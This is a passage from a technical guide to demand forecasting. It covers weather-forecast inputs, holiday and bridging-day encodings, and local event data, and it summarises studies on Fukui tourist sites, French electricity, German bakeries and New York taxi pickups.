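| Available history | Decades | The length of the archive |
| Long lead times | Overreacts to unreliable forecasts | Discounts them |
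| After a change of weather model | Coefficients remain valid | Coefficients may need new estimates |

Ludwig and colleagues trained their demand model on observed weather to capture the real relationship without bias from the forecasts. They then used the previous 30 days of forecast errors to correct each weather forecast before entering it into the model. This keeps most of the advantages of training on observed weather and of training on forecasts. In a linear model, halving the forecast departure and applying a coefficient of 0.02 gives the same result as applying 0.01 to the original departure. The correction also needs much less history than a full demand model.

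Spoek and colleagues gave their pretrained models both measured and forecast temperatures for the past, but only forecast temperatures for the future. The models could then compare past forecasts with the weather and heat demand that followed. This version had the lowest error of those they tried with forecast weather.

### Visitor numbers at three sites in Fukui

Khanzada and colleagues replayed the weather forecasts that had been issued for three tourist sites in Fukui, Japan, at seven lead times. Cameras count people at the main railway station and at Tojinbo, a coastal cliff, and count cars at the Rainbow Line, a mountaintop park. The data cover 22 months, from December 2024 to October 2026, and the final 12 months are the test period.

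One model used the weekday, public holidays, the month and recent counts to forecast each day's total one to seven days ahead. A second version added rain, wind, sunshine and temperature. It was trained on observed weather but tested with weather forecasts issued the same number of days ahead as its own forecasts. The ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals.

| | Station | Cliff | Summit park |
|---|---|---|---|
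| Change in count with 10 mm of rain | −3% (−6 to −1) | −9% (−13 to −5) | −37% (−47 to −24) |
| WAPE 1 day ahead, no weather | 11.88% | 23.29% | 33.95% |
| WAPE 1 day ahead, issued forecast | 12.04% | 21.57% | 27.38% |
| Difference in points | +0.2 (−0.1 to +0.5) | −1.7 (−3.4 to −0.3) | −6.6 (−9.5 to −3.6) |
| WAPE 3 days ahead, no weather | 14.43% | 27.16% | 38.50% |
| WAPE 3 days ahead, issued forecast | 14.67% | 26.04% | 31.87% |
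| Difference in points | +0.2 (0.0 to +0.6) | −1.1 (−3.0 to +0.7) | −6.6 (−9.7 to −3.6) |

Weather forecasts helped most where visits depended most on the weather. At the summit park, they cut the error three days ahead from 38.5% to 31.9%, and the improvement remained statistically significant up to five days ahead. They did not improve accuracy at the station. The evidence for the cliff is mixed, with significant improvements at one and seven days ahead that did not hold up in a stricter check.

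Another version of the summit park's model used observed weather. One day ahead, its WAPE was 26.8%, 0.6 points better than with the issued weather forecast, so the issued forecast kept 92% of the gain from observed weather (interval 66 to 113%). It kept 94% at three days (73 to 119%) and 23% at six (−29 to 56%). The one- and three-day intervals extend past 100%, so the issued forecast may have done as well as observed weather at those ranges. The six-day interval includes zero, so the issued forecast may not have helped by then.

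Part of the fall at six days probably comes from training the model on observed weather, which makes it react to 20 mm of predicted rain just as strongly six days ahead as one day ahead. Khanzada and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training on archived forecasts for each lead time. The 23% applies only to this model, and one trained as they suggest might gain more from six-day weather forecasts.

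The forecasts also improved a staffing decision. On busy days the summit park opens a second car park, which needs a shuttle and extra staff. Adding weather data raised the share of correct warnings, among those issued three days ahead, from 60% to 82%. The share of openings that the model predicted rose only from 55% to 59%, so the main benefit was fewer false alarms.

Twenty-two months of data cover each season only once or twice, which is little for a site with heavy winter snow. The counts are of detections rather than visitors. The cliff camera recorded about five detections for each visitor in the official figures, presumably because people pass it more than once. The test also used Open-Meteo's archive instead of the Japanese weather service's own forecasts. Nobody has yet checked whether the warnings would change how the operator schedules staff.

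### Combining three weather forecasts for French electricity

A company can use several weather forecasts together. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) used three to forecast French national electricity demand 24 hours ahead. One came from Météo-France, the national weather service. The other two came from ECMWF and consisted of a single detailed forecast and one from its ensemble, a set of runs with slightly different starting conditions. The temperature forecasts differed noticeably, and the differences between pairs had standard deviations of 0.57 to 0.74 °C.

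They trained a separate demand model on each weather source and then combined the three demand forecasts in four ways: a plain average, fixed weights estimated from 2021 and 2022, weights that changed with recent accuracy, and weights that depended on the predicted temperature. The last method gave Météo-France more weight in hot weather and ECMWF more in cold. The table shows the RMSE in megawatts.

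| Weather source or combination | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Météo-France | 1,117 | 1,004 |
| ECMWF, single forecast | 1,112 | 1,000 |
| ECMWF, ensemble | 1,251 | 1,072 |
| Plain average | 1,097 | 957 |
| Fixed weights | 1,085 | 961 |
| Weights based on recent accuracy | 1,090 | 958 |
| Weights based on temperature | 1,082 | 960 |

In 2024 the plain average had an RMSE 4.3% below that of the best single source, even though it gave a third of the weight to the worst one. In 2023 the reduction was 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for the most elaborate method. The four combinations performed so similarly that a company could reasonably start with the plain average. De Vilmarest and colleagues preferred fixed weights, which performed slightly better over the two years and added little complexity.

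Averaging works because the errors partly cancel. If the three demand forecasts had equally large and uncorrelated errors, their average would have an RMSE 42% lower than that of a single forecast. The 2024 figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the errors, so much less of the error cancelled. A high correlation is expected because the three models share the same demand history and structure, and the weather sources often miss the same change in temperature.

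The study estimated the fixed weights on 2021 and 2022 only, although the demand models had a longer training period, because the weather services had changed their forecasts over those years and the early ones no longer represented the current product. A longer archive of weather forecasts is therefore not always better. The study also has no version with observed weather, so it can't show how much of the remaining error comes from errors in the weather forecasts.

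### From uncertain weather to a range of demand

Weather forecasts are more certain on some days than others, and a grid operator needs to know when demand could be far from the central estimate. Disagreement between weather sources gives some indication of this. Suppose demand forecasts based on three different weather sources are 59,800, 60,000 and 60,200 MW for Tuesday, and 58,000, 60,000 and 62,000 MW for Wednesday. The average is 60,000 MW for both days, but the forecast for Wednesday should have a wider range.

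de Vilmarest and colleagues let the width depend on the day. They treat the error of the combined forecast as normally distributed with standard deviation s, and fit a second model that predicts s from the calendar, temperature, cloud cover, demand level and the first model's own estimate of uncertainty. They then add the standard deviation of the three demand forecasts, which is 200 MW on Tuesday and 2,000 MW on Wednesday in the example. If past errors were larger when the sources disagreed, the model learns to predict a larger s. It might predict 800 MW for Tuesday and 1,400 MW for Wednesday. The range that should contain demand 98% of the time would then be 60,000 ± 1,860 MW on Tuesday and ± 3,260 MW on Wednesday.

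The model has to learn this relationship from past errors, because disagreement between weather services does not directly give a range for demand. Three services can agree and all be wrong, and demand would vary even if everyone knew the weather exactly. In France, combining the sources and modelling s reduced the error score by 18% at the bottom of the 98% range and by 11% at the top, compared with a simpler model using only Météo-France. Adding the disagreement increased those reductions to 21% and 17%. Adding it made little difference to the average score over the whole range, which gives the extremes little weight.

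An ensemble from a single weather service allows a more direct method, in which the company runs the demand model once for each member and looks at the spread of the results. This also handles nonlinear responses correctly. Suppose cooling starts at 24 °C, and half the members predict 20 °C and half predict 28 °C. The average temperature of 24 °C gives no cooling degree days, but averaging the members' cooling degree days gives 2.

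Raw ensembles tend to be biased and too narrow. Ludwig and colleagues corrected both problems in ECMWF's ensemble before drawing 1,000 weather scenarios for the British demand model. Correcting each weather variable separately can produce combinations that wouldn't occur together, or a warm Tuesday followed by an implausibly cold Wednesday. To prevent this, Ludwig and colleagues arranged the corrected values in the same rank order as the original members. One day ahead, correction alone reduced the error score for the full range of demand by 2%, and correction with reordering reduced it by 11%. Six days ahead, correction with reordering reduced it by only 2%. The ranges were still slightly too narrow, with fewer than 95% of actual values inside the 95% range.

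*Incorporating Weather Uncertainty in Energy Forecasts* (Reeze, van Es and Schilders, 2026) describes a test at Alliander, a Dutch grid company, that replaced the single weather forecast with low, middle and high values from an ensemble. The paper reports better accuracy and better detection of peaks, but gives no figures. It describes the links between weather variables as an unsolved difficulty.

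### Machine-learned weather models

Conventional weather models solve physical equations. Newer ones learn from decades of past weather and run much faster, and some are more accurate. In one comparison from *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025), Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's single physics-based forecast for all three surface variables at every lead time. But *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was substantially more accurate than its machine-learned one, although statistical correction removed much of the difference.

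Neither comparison measured demand. The closest work is *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid*, from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec. In it, Bodnar, Rousseau-Rizzi and colleagues (2025) adapted a machine-learned weather model to local measurements. Its average error was lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based model, by 15% for temperature and 35% for precipitation. They expect this to improve electricity demand forecasts, but they evaluated the model only on weather and ice. The research institute EPRI, in its *Load Forecasting Initiative*, advises grid operators to prepare for machine-learned weather models and to validate their performance.

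A better weather forecast is likely to improve the demand forecast by less than the weather forecast itself improves. At the Fukui summit park, a perfect weather forecast would have reduced the one-day demand error only from 27.4% to 26.8%. In Munich it would have reduced the error by 7 to 9%. The benefit could be larger at longer lead times, where current weather forecasts lose most of their value, and a faster weather model might also have a newer run ready by 18:00. A company can measure the benefit by running the same demand model with each weather feed for the same past issue times and comparing the demand errors.

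## Encoding public holidays and the days around them

Holiday dates are known when the demand forecast is issued, so public holidays avoid the problems that come with weather forecasts. However, each holiday occurs only once a year. An encoding is the set of inputs that represents holidays in the model. A more detailed encoding can describe each holiday more accurately, but it needs more coefficients and leaves fewer days from which to estimate each one.

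The simplest encoding is the single yes/no indicator from the basic regression. It adds one coefficient, so the model multiplies demand by the same factor on every holiday. If the delivery company's orders rise on New Year's Day and fall on Easter Monday, the indicator gives both days the average effect, which is wrong for each.

Giving each holiday its own indicator removes that assumption. The open-source forecasting library Prophet works this way, and *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) gives the formula:

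holiday effectₜ = κ₁ × 1(t in D₁) + κ₂ × 1(t in D₂) + …

D₁ is the set of dates on which holiday 1 occurs, the indicator 1(t in D₁) is 1 on those dates and 0 otherwise, and κ₁ is the holiday's effect. The German state of Baden-Württemberg has 12 public holidays, so a daily model needs 12 holiday coefficients. A half-hourly model with a separate daily curve for each holiday needs 12 × 48 = 576 holiday coefficients.

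Some datasets store the type of holiday as a number instead. *Enhancing Ride-Hailing Forecasting at DiDi with Multi-View Geospatial Representation Learning* (2026) uses one categorical input, with a code for each type of holiday in the official Chinese schedule. A linear model needs these codes converted into indicators, because otherwise its estimated effect for holiday 6 would be twice that for holiday 3.

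Grouping similar holidays is a compromise, with one coefficient for each group. Electricity forecasters most often use only two or three broad groups of days, according to López (2021). *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026) uses four: workdays, weekends, holidays, and weekdays between a holiday and a weekend.

A forecaster can also treat a holiday as a Sunday by changing its day-of-the-week input. This adds no coefficients, but it assumes that people behave on a holiday Thursday as they do on an ordinary Sunday. The assumption is more plausible in Germany than in many countries, because German law applies the same rules on work and shop opening to Sundays and public holidays.

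Finally, a window adds inputs for the days before and after the holiday. The forecasting tool in Google's BigQuery database, described in *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025), estimates a separate effect for each day in the window. When windows overlap, as they do at Christmas, adding their effects would count the same time off twice. If two overlapping holidays have effects of −0.30 and −0.20 on the log scale, the tool uses −0.30 instead of −0.50.

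| Encoding | Assumption | Coefficients for 12 holidays, daily data |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | All holidays have the same effect | 1 |
| One indicator per holiday | Each holiday has the same effect every year | 12 |
| Three groups | Holidays in a group have the same effect | 3 |
| Treated as a Sunday | A holiday is like an ordinary Sunday | 0 |
| Shared window of three days | All holidays have the same effect on each day of the window | 3 |
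| Separate windows of three days | Each holiday has its own effect on each day | Up to 36 |

### Days before and after a holiday

A proximity day is a day just before or after a holiday when demand is also unusual. Huber (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Support for perishable Goods*, a thesis on bakery sales, gives several reasons. Customers stock up the day before a holiday, and if the shop was closed on the holiday, they may make missed purchases the day after. Many people also take extra time off.

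A bridging day joins a holiday to a weekend, such as the Friday after a Thursday holiday. It usually needs its own input because many people take it off. Arora and Taylor found that electricity use in France was lower on bridging days than on other proximity days. A delivery company's orders could rise or fall, because offices could order fewer lunches while people at home order more.

Bridging days are even rarer than holidays. A holiday on a fixed date falls on a Tuesday or Thursday in about two years out of seven, so three years of data contain, on average, less than one bridging day for each such holiday. Forecasters therefore usually need to pool bridging days across holidays.

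With hourly data, the holiday window can start at any hour. *Lasso estimation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016) uses a 36-hour window that begins at 18:00 the day before. With one coefficient per hour, two groups of holidays would need 72 coefficients, and ten separate holidays would need 360. In *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, Zimmermann and Ziel (2024) run the window from midday the day before the holiday to midday the day after. They describe those 48 hours with a smooth curve built from eight components instead of 48 separate coefficients.

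Shop closures need a separate input because zero sales on a closed day do not mean zero demand. Suppose half of a chain's shops close on Easter Monday and the rest sell 10% more than usual. Average sales per shop fall by 45%, and a shared holiday effect of that size would be wrong for every shop. The chain should leave closed days out of the training data and set their forecasts to zero. It should still mark the days around each closure, because sales at the affected shops change on those days too.

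School holidays also need their own indicator, since many parents go to work while their children are at home. *Improving Short-Term Heat Load Forecasts with Calendar and Holiday Data* (Dahl, Brun and colleagues, 2018) uses them as an input to district heating forecasts. School holidays last for weeks, so a few years of data contain many examples. But if the summer break falls on nearly the same dates every year, the model can't easily separate its effect from that of the season.

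### Fixed dates, fixed weekdays and moving calendars

Holidays with a fixed date, such as 1 May, fall on a different weekday each year, and their effect on electricity demand depends heavily on which weekday it is. When 1 May fell on a Sunday in 2016, German demand barely changed, because most workplaces would have been closed anyway.

Estimating a separate effect for every combination of holiday and weekday would take decades of data. Zimmermann and Ziel instead multiply each fixed-date holiday's curve by a factor calculated from ordinary weeks:

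factor = (usual demand − Sunday demand) / (midweek demand − Sunday demand)

All three values are for the same hour of the day. "Usual" refers to the day of the week the holiday falls on, and midweek is the average of Tuesday to Thursday. If demand at noon is usually 60 GW midweek, 50 GW on Saturdays and 45 GW on Sundays, the factor is 1 for an average midweek day, 5 / 15 = 0.33 for a Saturday and 0 for a Sunday. The factor adjusts the holiday's effect for the day of the week without adding any coefficients.

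The weekday a holiday falls on also affects weekly totals. In *LLMForecaster* (2024), a study of online retail, Valentine's Day fell on a Monday or Tuesday in the training data, so most last-minute shopping took place the week before. In the test year it fell on a Wednesday, and the model forecast too much demand for the week before the holiday and too little for the week of the holiday.

Holidays linked to Easter keep their weekday but can move by up to a month. Good Friday is two days before Easter Sunday, Ascension Day 39 days after it and Whit Monday 50 days after it. Their effects tend to be more stable from year to year than those of fixed-date holidays, but the forecaster has to compute each year's date. A model that uses demand from 52 weeks earlier will often compare Good Friday with an ordinary Friday.

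Holidays set by lunar calendars can change both date and weekday from year to year. The Chinese Spring Festival falls between late January and late February, while Islamic holidays come about 11 days earlier each year in the Western calendar. Some countries confirm the start of an Islamic holiday only after sighting the new moon, so its date may still be uncertain when the forecast is issued. For all moving holidays, the model should compare days by their position relative to the holiday, such as three days before it.

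*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system in which language-model agents revise a forecast before people use it. For the 2026 Spring Festival, the system made one correction for the decline before the holiday and another for the holiday itself.

| Method | MAPE, 15–23 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| TimesFM | 262.76% |
| Prophet | 155.95% |
| Forecast revised by agents | 32.84% |

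TimesFM kept its forecast at the pre-holiday level throughout the festival, and Prophet applied a fairly uniform holiday effect that was too small. MAPE exaggerates the gap because demand was so low, but the revised forecast also had an MAE 80% below Prophet's. The test covers a single festival, so it can't show how reliable such corrections are from year to year.

### Estimating a holiday effect from three examples

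Suppose the effect of Christmas Day on orders varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10%. With three past Christmases, the standard error of the average effect is 10% / √3 = 5.8%. The next Christmas will also differ from the long-run average, so the typical forecast error is √(10² + 5.8²) = 11.5%. Cutting the standard error to 2% would take 25 years of data, and people's habits would probably change in that time.

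Pooling 12 similar holidays into one coefficient provides 36 examples over three years and reduces the standard error to 1.7%. But it also adds an error for each holiday equal to that holiday's difference from the average. In this example, pooling is more accurate than separate estimates only if the holidays' true effects have a standard deviation below 5.8%.

A model can also pool partially by moving each holiday's estimate towards a common value. Prophet does this with a prior, an assumption about the likely size of effects before the model uses the data. The prior is centred on zero, and its standard deviation is a setting that the user can change. If that setting is 0.10 and the standard error of the holiday's average effect is 0.058, the weight on the data is:

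0.10² / (0.10² + 0.058²) = 0.75

An average effect of −0.30 on the log scale then becomes −0.225. This protects against mistaking one strange day for a holiday effect, but it also shrinks large effects that are real. It would often be better to move the estimate towards the average effect of similar holidays rather than towards zero. If that average is −0.20, the same weight gives −0.275.

Pooling shops reduces the error only up to a point, because their data all cover the same few Christmases. Suppose the 10% variation combines a 6% variation shared by all shops with an 8% variation specific to each shop. Averaging 100 shops reduces the standard error from 5.8% to 3.5%, and adding thousands more would barely reduce it further. Pooling can also mislead when a holiday affects shops differently, since it may empty a bakery in an office district and fill one near a park.

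### French electricity on special days

Arora and Taylor avoided a coefficient for each holiday by choosing the past holiday most useful for forecasting the next one. They used half-hourly French electricity demand from 2001 to 2009 and kept the last year for testing. That year had 24 special days, including public holidays, bridging days and most of the days around Christmas.

Their seasonal autoregressive moving average (SARMA) model predicts demand from recent demand, recent forecast errors, and demand at the same time on the previous day, in the previous week and in the previous year. For an ordinary day, the yearly comparison is usually with the day 52 weeks earlier. For a special day, a rule selects a past special day instead, and the model uses separate coefficients for that comparison.

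The rule sorts special days into seven categories, separating holidays from proximity days, weekdays from weekends, bridging days from other proximity days, and days before a holiday from days after it. It then takes the most recent match from a similar time of year. For the Friday after Ascension Day in 2009, it chose the corresponding Friday in 2007. The 2008 Friday would have been a poor match because Ascension Day coincided with Labour Day on 1 May that year.

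The table shows the MAPE on the special days of 2009.

| Method | 1–3 hours ahead | 22–24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Demand on the most recent Sunday | 11.66% | 11.71% |
| Demand on the same special day last year | 10.49% | 10.65% |
| SARMA, no holiday information | 1.13% | 7.29% |
| SARMA, holiday indicators | 1.12% | 7.08% |
| SARMA, past day chosen by the rule | 0.53% | 3.22% |

The rule more than halved the error at both lead times. Even without holiday information, the error was small a few hours ahead because recent demand was already low. The indicators helped very little, but they only marked the half-hours when demand on that holiday a year earlier had differed from normal by 10–20% or by more than 20%. Prophet instead uses a separate indicator for each holiday, and the study doesn't show that this approach would fail.

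The rule was less useful in other models. With the same rule, the error at 22–24 hours was 6.90% for an exponential smoothing model and 6.69% for a neural network. The SARMA result also comes from a single year. Arora and Taylor identified proximity days from the demand data, apparently including the test year, which may have made the result look somewhat better than it would be in live use.

### Holiday sales in German bakeries

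Huber and Stuckenschmidt (2020), in *Daily retail demand forecasting using machine learning*, studied a bakery chain in which many shops open on public holidays. The more detailed results in Huber's thesis cover eight product categories in 141 shops, or 1,128 daily series. The models trained on data from October 2014 to January 2017 and forecast sales two days ahead from February to June 2017. The test period included Carnival, Easter and the spring holidays but not Christmas.

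The table shows errors for exponential smoothing applied to past sales. Each value is the MAE relative to the same model's MAE on ordinary days. The "Holiday" column also includes other special days, such as Carnival.

| Adjustment | Holiday | Day before | Day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06 | 1.66 | 1.74 |
| Public holiday treated as a Sunday | 2.20 | – | – |
| Past effect in the same shop | 1.72 | 1.37 | 1.42 |
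| Average past effect in similar shops | 1.73 | 1.35 | 1.42 |

Treating public holidays as Sundays removed nearly half of the holiday error. The two versions with past effects did better because they started from Sunday sales and corrected for the particular holiday. Pooling similar shops made no significant difference, which fits the argument that adding shops does not add holidays.

The machine-learning models also received each holiday's past effects on sales as inputs, with more weight on recent years. If sales on a holiday were 30% above the usual level in 2015 and 20% above it in 2016, counting 2016 twice gives an input of 23.3% for 2017. The models were trained on data from all the shops and products together.

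Compared with exponential smoothing with the average effect from similar shops, the best neural network's MAE was 6% lower on holidays, 7% lower the day before, 18% lower the day after and 3% lower on ordinary days. Huber suggests that the days around different holidays resemble each other, so the network had more examples to learn from. But the machine-learning models used more than 250 inputs, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from the holiday inputs.

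### A newer test in 24 European countries

Zimmermann and Ziel measured the value of holiday inputs more directly by comparing the same model with and without them. They forecast hourly electricity demand up to a year ahead in 24 European countries, using data from 2015 to early 2024. The full model had curves for individual holidays and a separate curve for 18 December to 6 January. The table gives the MAE over all hours, including ordinary days.

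| Country | Without holiday inputs | With holiday inputs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.957 GW | 0.792 GW | 17% |
| Germany | 2.693 GW | 2.324 GW | 14% |
| Italy | 2.452 GW | 2.159 GW | 12% |
| France | 3.804 GW | 3.761 GW | 1% |
| Netherlands | 0.844 GW | 0.844 GW | 0% |

The reductions in Poland, Germany and Italy are large, given that holidays make up only a small part of the year. In France, electric heating makes temperature much more important, and removing the temperature inputs raised the error by 18%. The small French gain is consistent with Arora and Taylor's results in the table above, which cover only special days and lead times of at most a day. Zimmermann and Ziel removed all the holiday inputs together, so the relative value of the individual curves, the weekday factor and the Christmas period is unknown.

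### Errors in the following week

A model that uses past demand can also carry the effect of an unmarked holiday into the following week. Suppose the delivery company normally has 300 orders on a Monday but only 222 on a holiday Monday. If the model forecasts the next Monday as the average of the last two, it predicts 261 orders, which is 13% too low.

A holiday indicator corrects the forecast for the holiday itself, but it doesn't automatically correct the forecast a week later, when the indicator is back to 0 and the model still uses the holiday's 222 orders as an input. The company can replace that input with an estimate of normal demand. If the holiday multiplies orders by 0.74, the estimate is 222 / 0.74 = 300. The company can also use orders from the last ordinary Monday, or add an indicator for days that fall a week after a holiday.

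In Huber's bakery data, the simplest method forecast each day's sales by repeating those from the same weekday a week earlier. Its MAE, on the scale used above, was 1.26 on ordinary days and 3.53 one week after a special day. Replacing sales on special and proximity days in the method's input data with the last ordinary value for that weekday reduced the 3.53 to 1.26.

The same problem can damage the model during training. If demand is low on a holiday and normal a week later, the model may learn to give too little weight to the previous week's demand, even on ordinary days. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) notes that treating holidays properly can substantially improve forecasts for other days too. Incremona and De Nicolao (2021), in *Regularization methods for the short-term forecasting of the Italian electric load*, avoid the problem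 by excluding a day from the training data if either that day or the day a week earlier was special. The forecaster then needs another method for the excluded days.

Large neural networks have the same weakness when demand rises. Wolff, Olivares and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE Split Peak Attention DEcomposition*, found that Amazon's forecasting models kept forecasting high demand in the weeks after holidays and promotions. Their model replaces those peaks in the sales history with the last value from before the peak. It still needs past peaks to forecast the next holiday, so a separate component forecasts future peaks. Compared with one of Amazon's existing models, it reduced the error after peaks by 4.5% overall and by 30% for the most affected products.

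## Describing concerts, matches and other local events

A concert may be listed only on the venue's website and change demand in only a few streets, whereas a public holiday appears in an official calendar and affects a whole region. The delivery company therefore has to collect event details itself. It can keep one record per event and turn the fields into inputs for the forecast.

| Field | Example | Use in the model |
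|---|---|---|
| Venue | City Arena, 15,000 seats | Venue indicator, distance to each district |
| Start and end | Thursday, 20:00–22:30 | Hours until the start, hours since the end |
| Category | Rock concert | One indicator per category |
| Expected attendance | 12,000 | Number of visitors |
| First listed | 3 March, 10:15 | Decides which past forecasts could have used the record |
| Status changes | Cancelled on 2 June, 12:00 | Removes the event from later forecasts |

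An event counts as a known-future variable only after someone has announced it. If a band announces a surprise show on Tuesday morning, a replay of Monday's 18:00 forecast must leave it out. Old listings also tend to disappear. *Exploring Large Language Models for Human Mobility Prediction under Public Events* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that most event venues in New York list only upcoming events on their websites. The company should therefore save a dated copy of the listings every day, as it does with weather forecasts.

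Event categories are hard to collect because each website has its own. Rodrigues, Borysov and colleagues (2018), in *A Bayesian additive model for understanding public transport usage in special events*, gathered 376 events in Singapore from several websites and found the categories too different to combine. They instead searched the web for each event's title and venue and used the topics of the search results as inputs. A company that gets all its events from one ticketing site can use that site's categories.

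### Before and after an event

Taxi drop-offs near a venue rise before a concert, and pickups rise afterwards. Drop-offs are more spread out than pickups, because people arrive over an hour or two but mostly leave together. The table shows invented numbers of extra taxi trips around the arena for the concert above.

| Hour | Extra drop-offs | Extra pickups |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00–19:00 | 120 | 5 |
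| 19:00–20:00 | 240 | 10 |
| 20:00–21:00 | 60 | 5 |
| 21:00–22:00 | 0 | 20 |
| 22:00–23:00 | 0 | 310 |
| 23:00–24:00 | 0 | 180 |

An indicator for the hours of the concert itself would miss most of the drop-offs and many of the pickups. It is better to have a separate indicator, with its own coefficient, for each hour before the start and each hour after the end. A single input for the number of hours until the start doesn't work in a linear model, because the effect rises and then falls.

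The peaks can also differ in size. Around the Barclays Center, an arena in Brooklyn, Liang and colleagues found more taxi pickups than drop-offs, which suggests that many people come by other means and take a taxi home.

The profile also depends on the type of event. In the Singapore study, the time until the event started was the most influential input for predicting subway arrivals at a stadium. At an exhibition centre, where visitors can arrive all day, the time since the event started was also among the most influential inputs.

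Many event listings give no end time. *SeMob* (2025), a system for predicting movement in cities, has a language model estimate the missing duration from the type of event and explain its assumption. The paper includes the instructions given to the model. This approach is safer for a football match than for a concert. If the estimate is off by an hour, the forecast will have too many pickups in one hour and too few in another.

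### Overlapping events and duplicate listings

Two events on the same evening cause a problem for models that expect a fixed number of inputs. Some datasets, such as the one in *Enhancing Ride-Hailing Forecasting at DiDi with Multi-View Geospatial Representation Learning*, have a single event code for each period, which leaves no room for a second event. Adding the two events' inputs together doesn't solve the problem, because if one event starts in one hour and the other in five, the sum of six hours describes neither.

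In Singapore, Rodrigues and colleagues instead estimated an effect for each event and added up the effects:

arrivalsₜ = routineₜ + effect(event 1) + effect(event 2) + … + errorₜ

The routine part depends on the weekday, the time of day and holidays. The same function calculates every event's effect from the event's venue, timing and topics, and the effect cannot be negative. The table gives R², the share of the variation in half-hourly arrivals that each model explained, for periods when an event was under way or about to start.

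| Model | Stadium area | Exhibition centre |
|---|---|---|
| No event information | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Event inputs added together | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Separate effect for each event | 0.79 | 0.72 |

At the exhibition centre, which had up to eight events a day, the summed inputs gave a lower R² than no event information. Estimating separate effects barely raised R² above that of the model without events, but it reduced the relative absolute error by 18%. The data cover only five months, and the models could train on days after the ones they were tested on, so live forecasts would probably be somewhat less accurate.

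Adding the effects of overlapping events is a reasonable default when the events draw different people. The BigQuery tool keeps only the largest effect when holidays overlap, and it applies the same rule to events. For two concerts in different halls, it would leave out the smaller audience.

Duplicate listings cause the opposite error, because the model counts one audience twice. The Singapore study merged records with similar titles if they had the same venue and day. *Can LLMs Forecast Internet Traffic from Social Media?* (2025) describes a system that compares the meanings of the descriptions instead, so it can also catch duplicates that are worded differently.

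### Cancelled and unlisted events

The company should remove a cancelled event from its training data but keep it when testing forecasts made before the cancellation became public. Suppose nine concerts each added 300 orders and a tenth was cancelled. If the tenth stays in the training data as a concert, the average effect falls to 270 orders. If the organiser cancelled it at noon on Tuesday, a replay of Monday's forecast should still include the concert, because the company would have made the same error at the time.

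Listings are also incomplete, so a zero in the event column means only that the company found no event. Suppose 20 out of 100 Saturdays had a concert that added 300 orders, but the company recorded only 12 of them. The other eight count as ordinary Saturdays and raise the ordinary average by 8 × 300 / 88 = 27 orders. The estimated concert effect falls to 273 orders, a fairly small error. The error is larger on the next unlisted concert day, when the forecast is 273 orders too low.

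Event coverage that changes over time is worse. If the company's event feed began in 2025, the zeros before then are unknown values, and the model should not train on them as event-free days.

### Attendance

Attendance is often known only after the event. The company can use it to study how orders respond to crowds, but a forecast has to use information available when it is issued, such as the venue's capacity, tickets sold so far or attendance at similar events. *SeMob* uses a language model to estimate attendance from the venue's capacity and the type of event.

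A model should be trained on the same kind of attendance figure that it will receive when forecasting. Suppose it learns from actual attendance that each visitor brings 0.02 extra orders. A concert with 12,000 visitors then adds 240 orders. If the company enters the arena's capacity of 15,000 in the forecast, the model predicts 300 extra orders, which is 25% too many. A model trained on capacity would have avoided this bias by learning a lower rate per visitor. But capacity is the same for every concert at the arena, so the model can't use it to distinguish a famous band from an unknown one. Ticket sales can show that difference, but the company can train on them only if it saved the sales figures available when past forecasts were issued.

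### Taxi pickups at two New York venues

Event descriptions give some information about popularity that venue capacity does not. In *Combining time-series and textual data for taxi demand prediction in event areas*, Rodrigues, Markou and Pereira (2018) tested whether a neural network could use these descriptions to forecast the next day's taxi pickups. They chose the Barclays Center, which has 18,000 seats, and Terminal 5, a concert venue in Manhattan, because these had the most complete event records online. They counted pickups within a box extending 0.003 degrees in each direction from the venue, an area of roughly 670 by 500 metres.

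They collected 751 events from the Barclays Center's website and 315 for Terminal 5 from Facebook. The descriptions averaged 113 words for the Barclays Center and 20 for Terminal 5. Since a late concert sends people home after midnight, they also added inputs for its effect on the next day's total.

Before training, the researchers removed the weekly pattern by subtracting each weekday's average, calculated from the training data only. If Saturdays average 900 pickups and one Saturday had 1,050, the network's input is +150. The network predicts the next day's difference, and the final step adds that weekday's average back. This helps the network learn what makes a day unusual. The study found that removing the weekly pattern made even simple linear models hard to outperform.

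The text goes through several steps:

1. A cleaning program removes web formatting, reduces words to their dictionary form, and drops both very common words and words that occur only once.
2. A word embedding turns each remaining word into a list of 300 numbers. The numbers come from a model of which words occur together on Wikipedia, so "music" and "rock" get similar lists.
3. Three convolutional layers scan short runs of neighbouring words and learn which patterns go with unusual demand. After each layer, a pooling step keeps only the strongest responses.
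4. An attention step gives more weight to the text features that matter most, given recent demand.
5. The last layer combines the result with what the network has learned from past pickups, weather and event indicators.

The table shows the MAE in pickups per day for the more accurate of the study's two networks. Each row adds an input to the ones above it.

| Inputs | Barclays, all days | Barclays, event days | Terminal 5, all days | Terminal 5, event days |
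|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past pickups | 120.8 | 134.5 | 181.4 | 202.8 |
| + weather | 119.8 | 134.2 | 180.7 | 200.3 |
| + event indicators | 95.6 | 110.6 | 168.1 | 199.6 |
| + event text | 93.2 | 108.4 | 152.6 | 190.2 |

At the Barclays Center, adding event indicators cut the forecast error by 20%, and adding text about the events cut it by only another 2.5%. At Terminal 5, the indicators cut the error by 7% and the text by a further 9%. An indicator gives every event the same average effect, so text should help most where some events draw far more taxi passengers than others.

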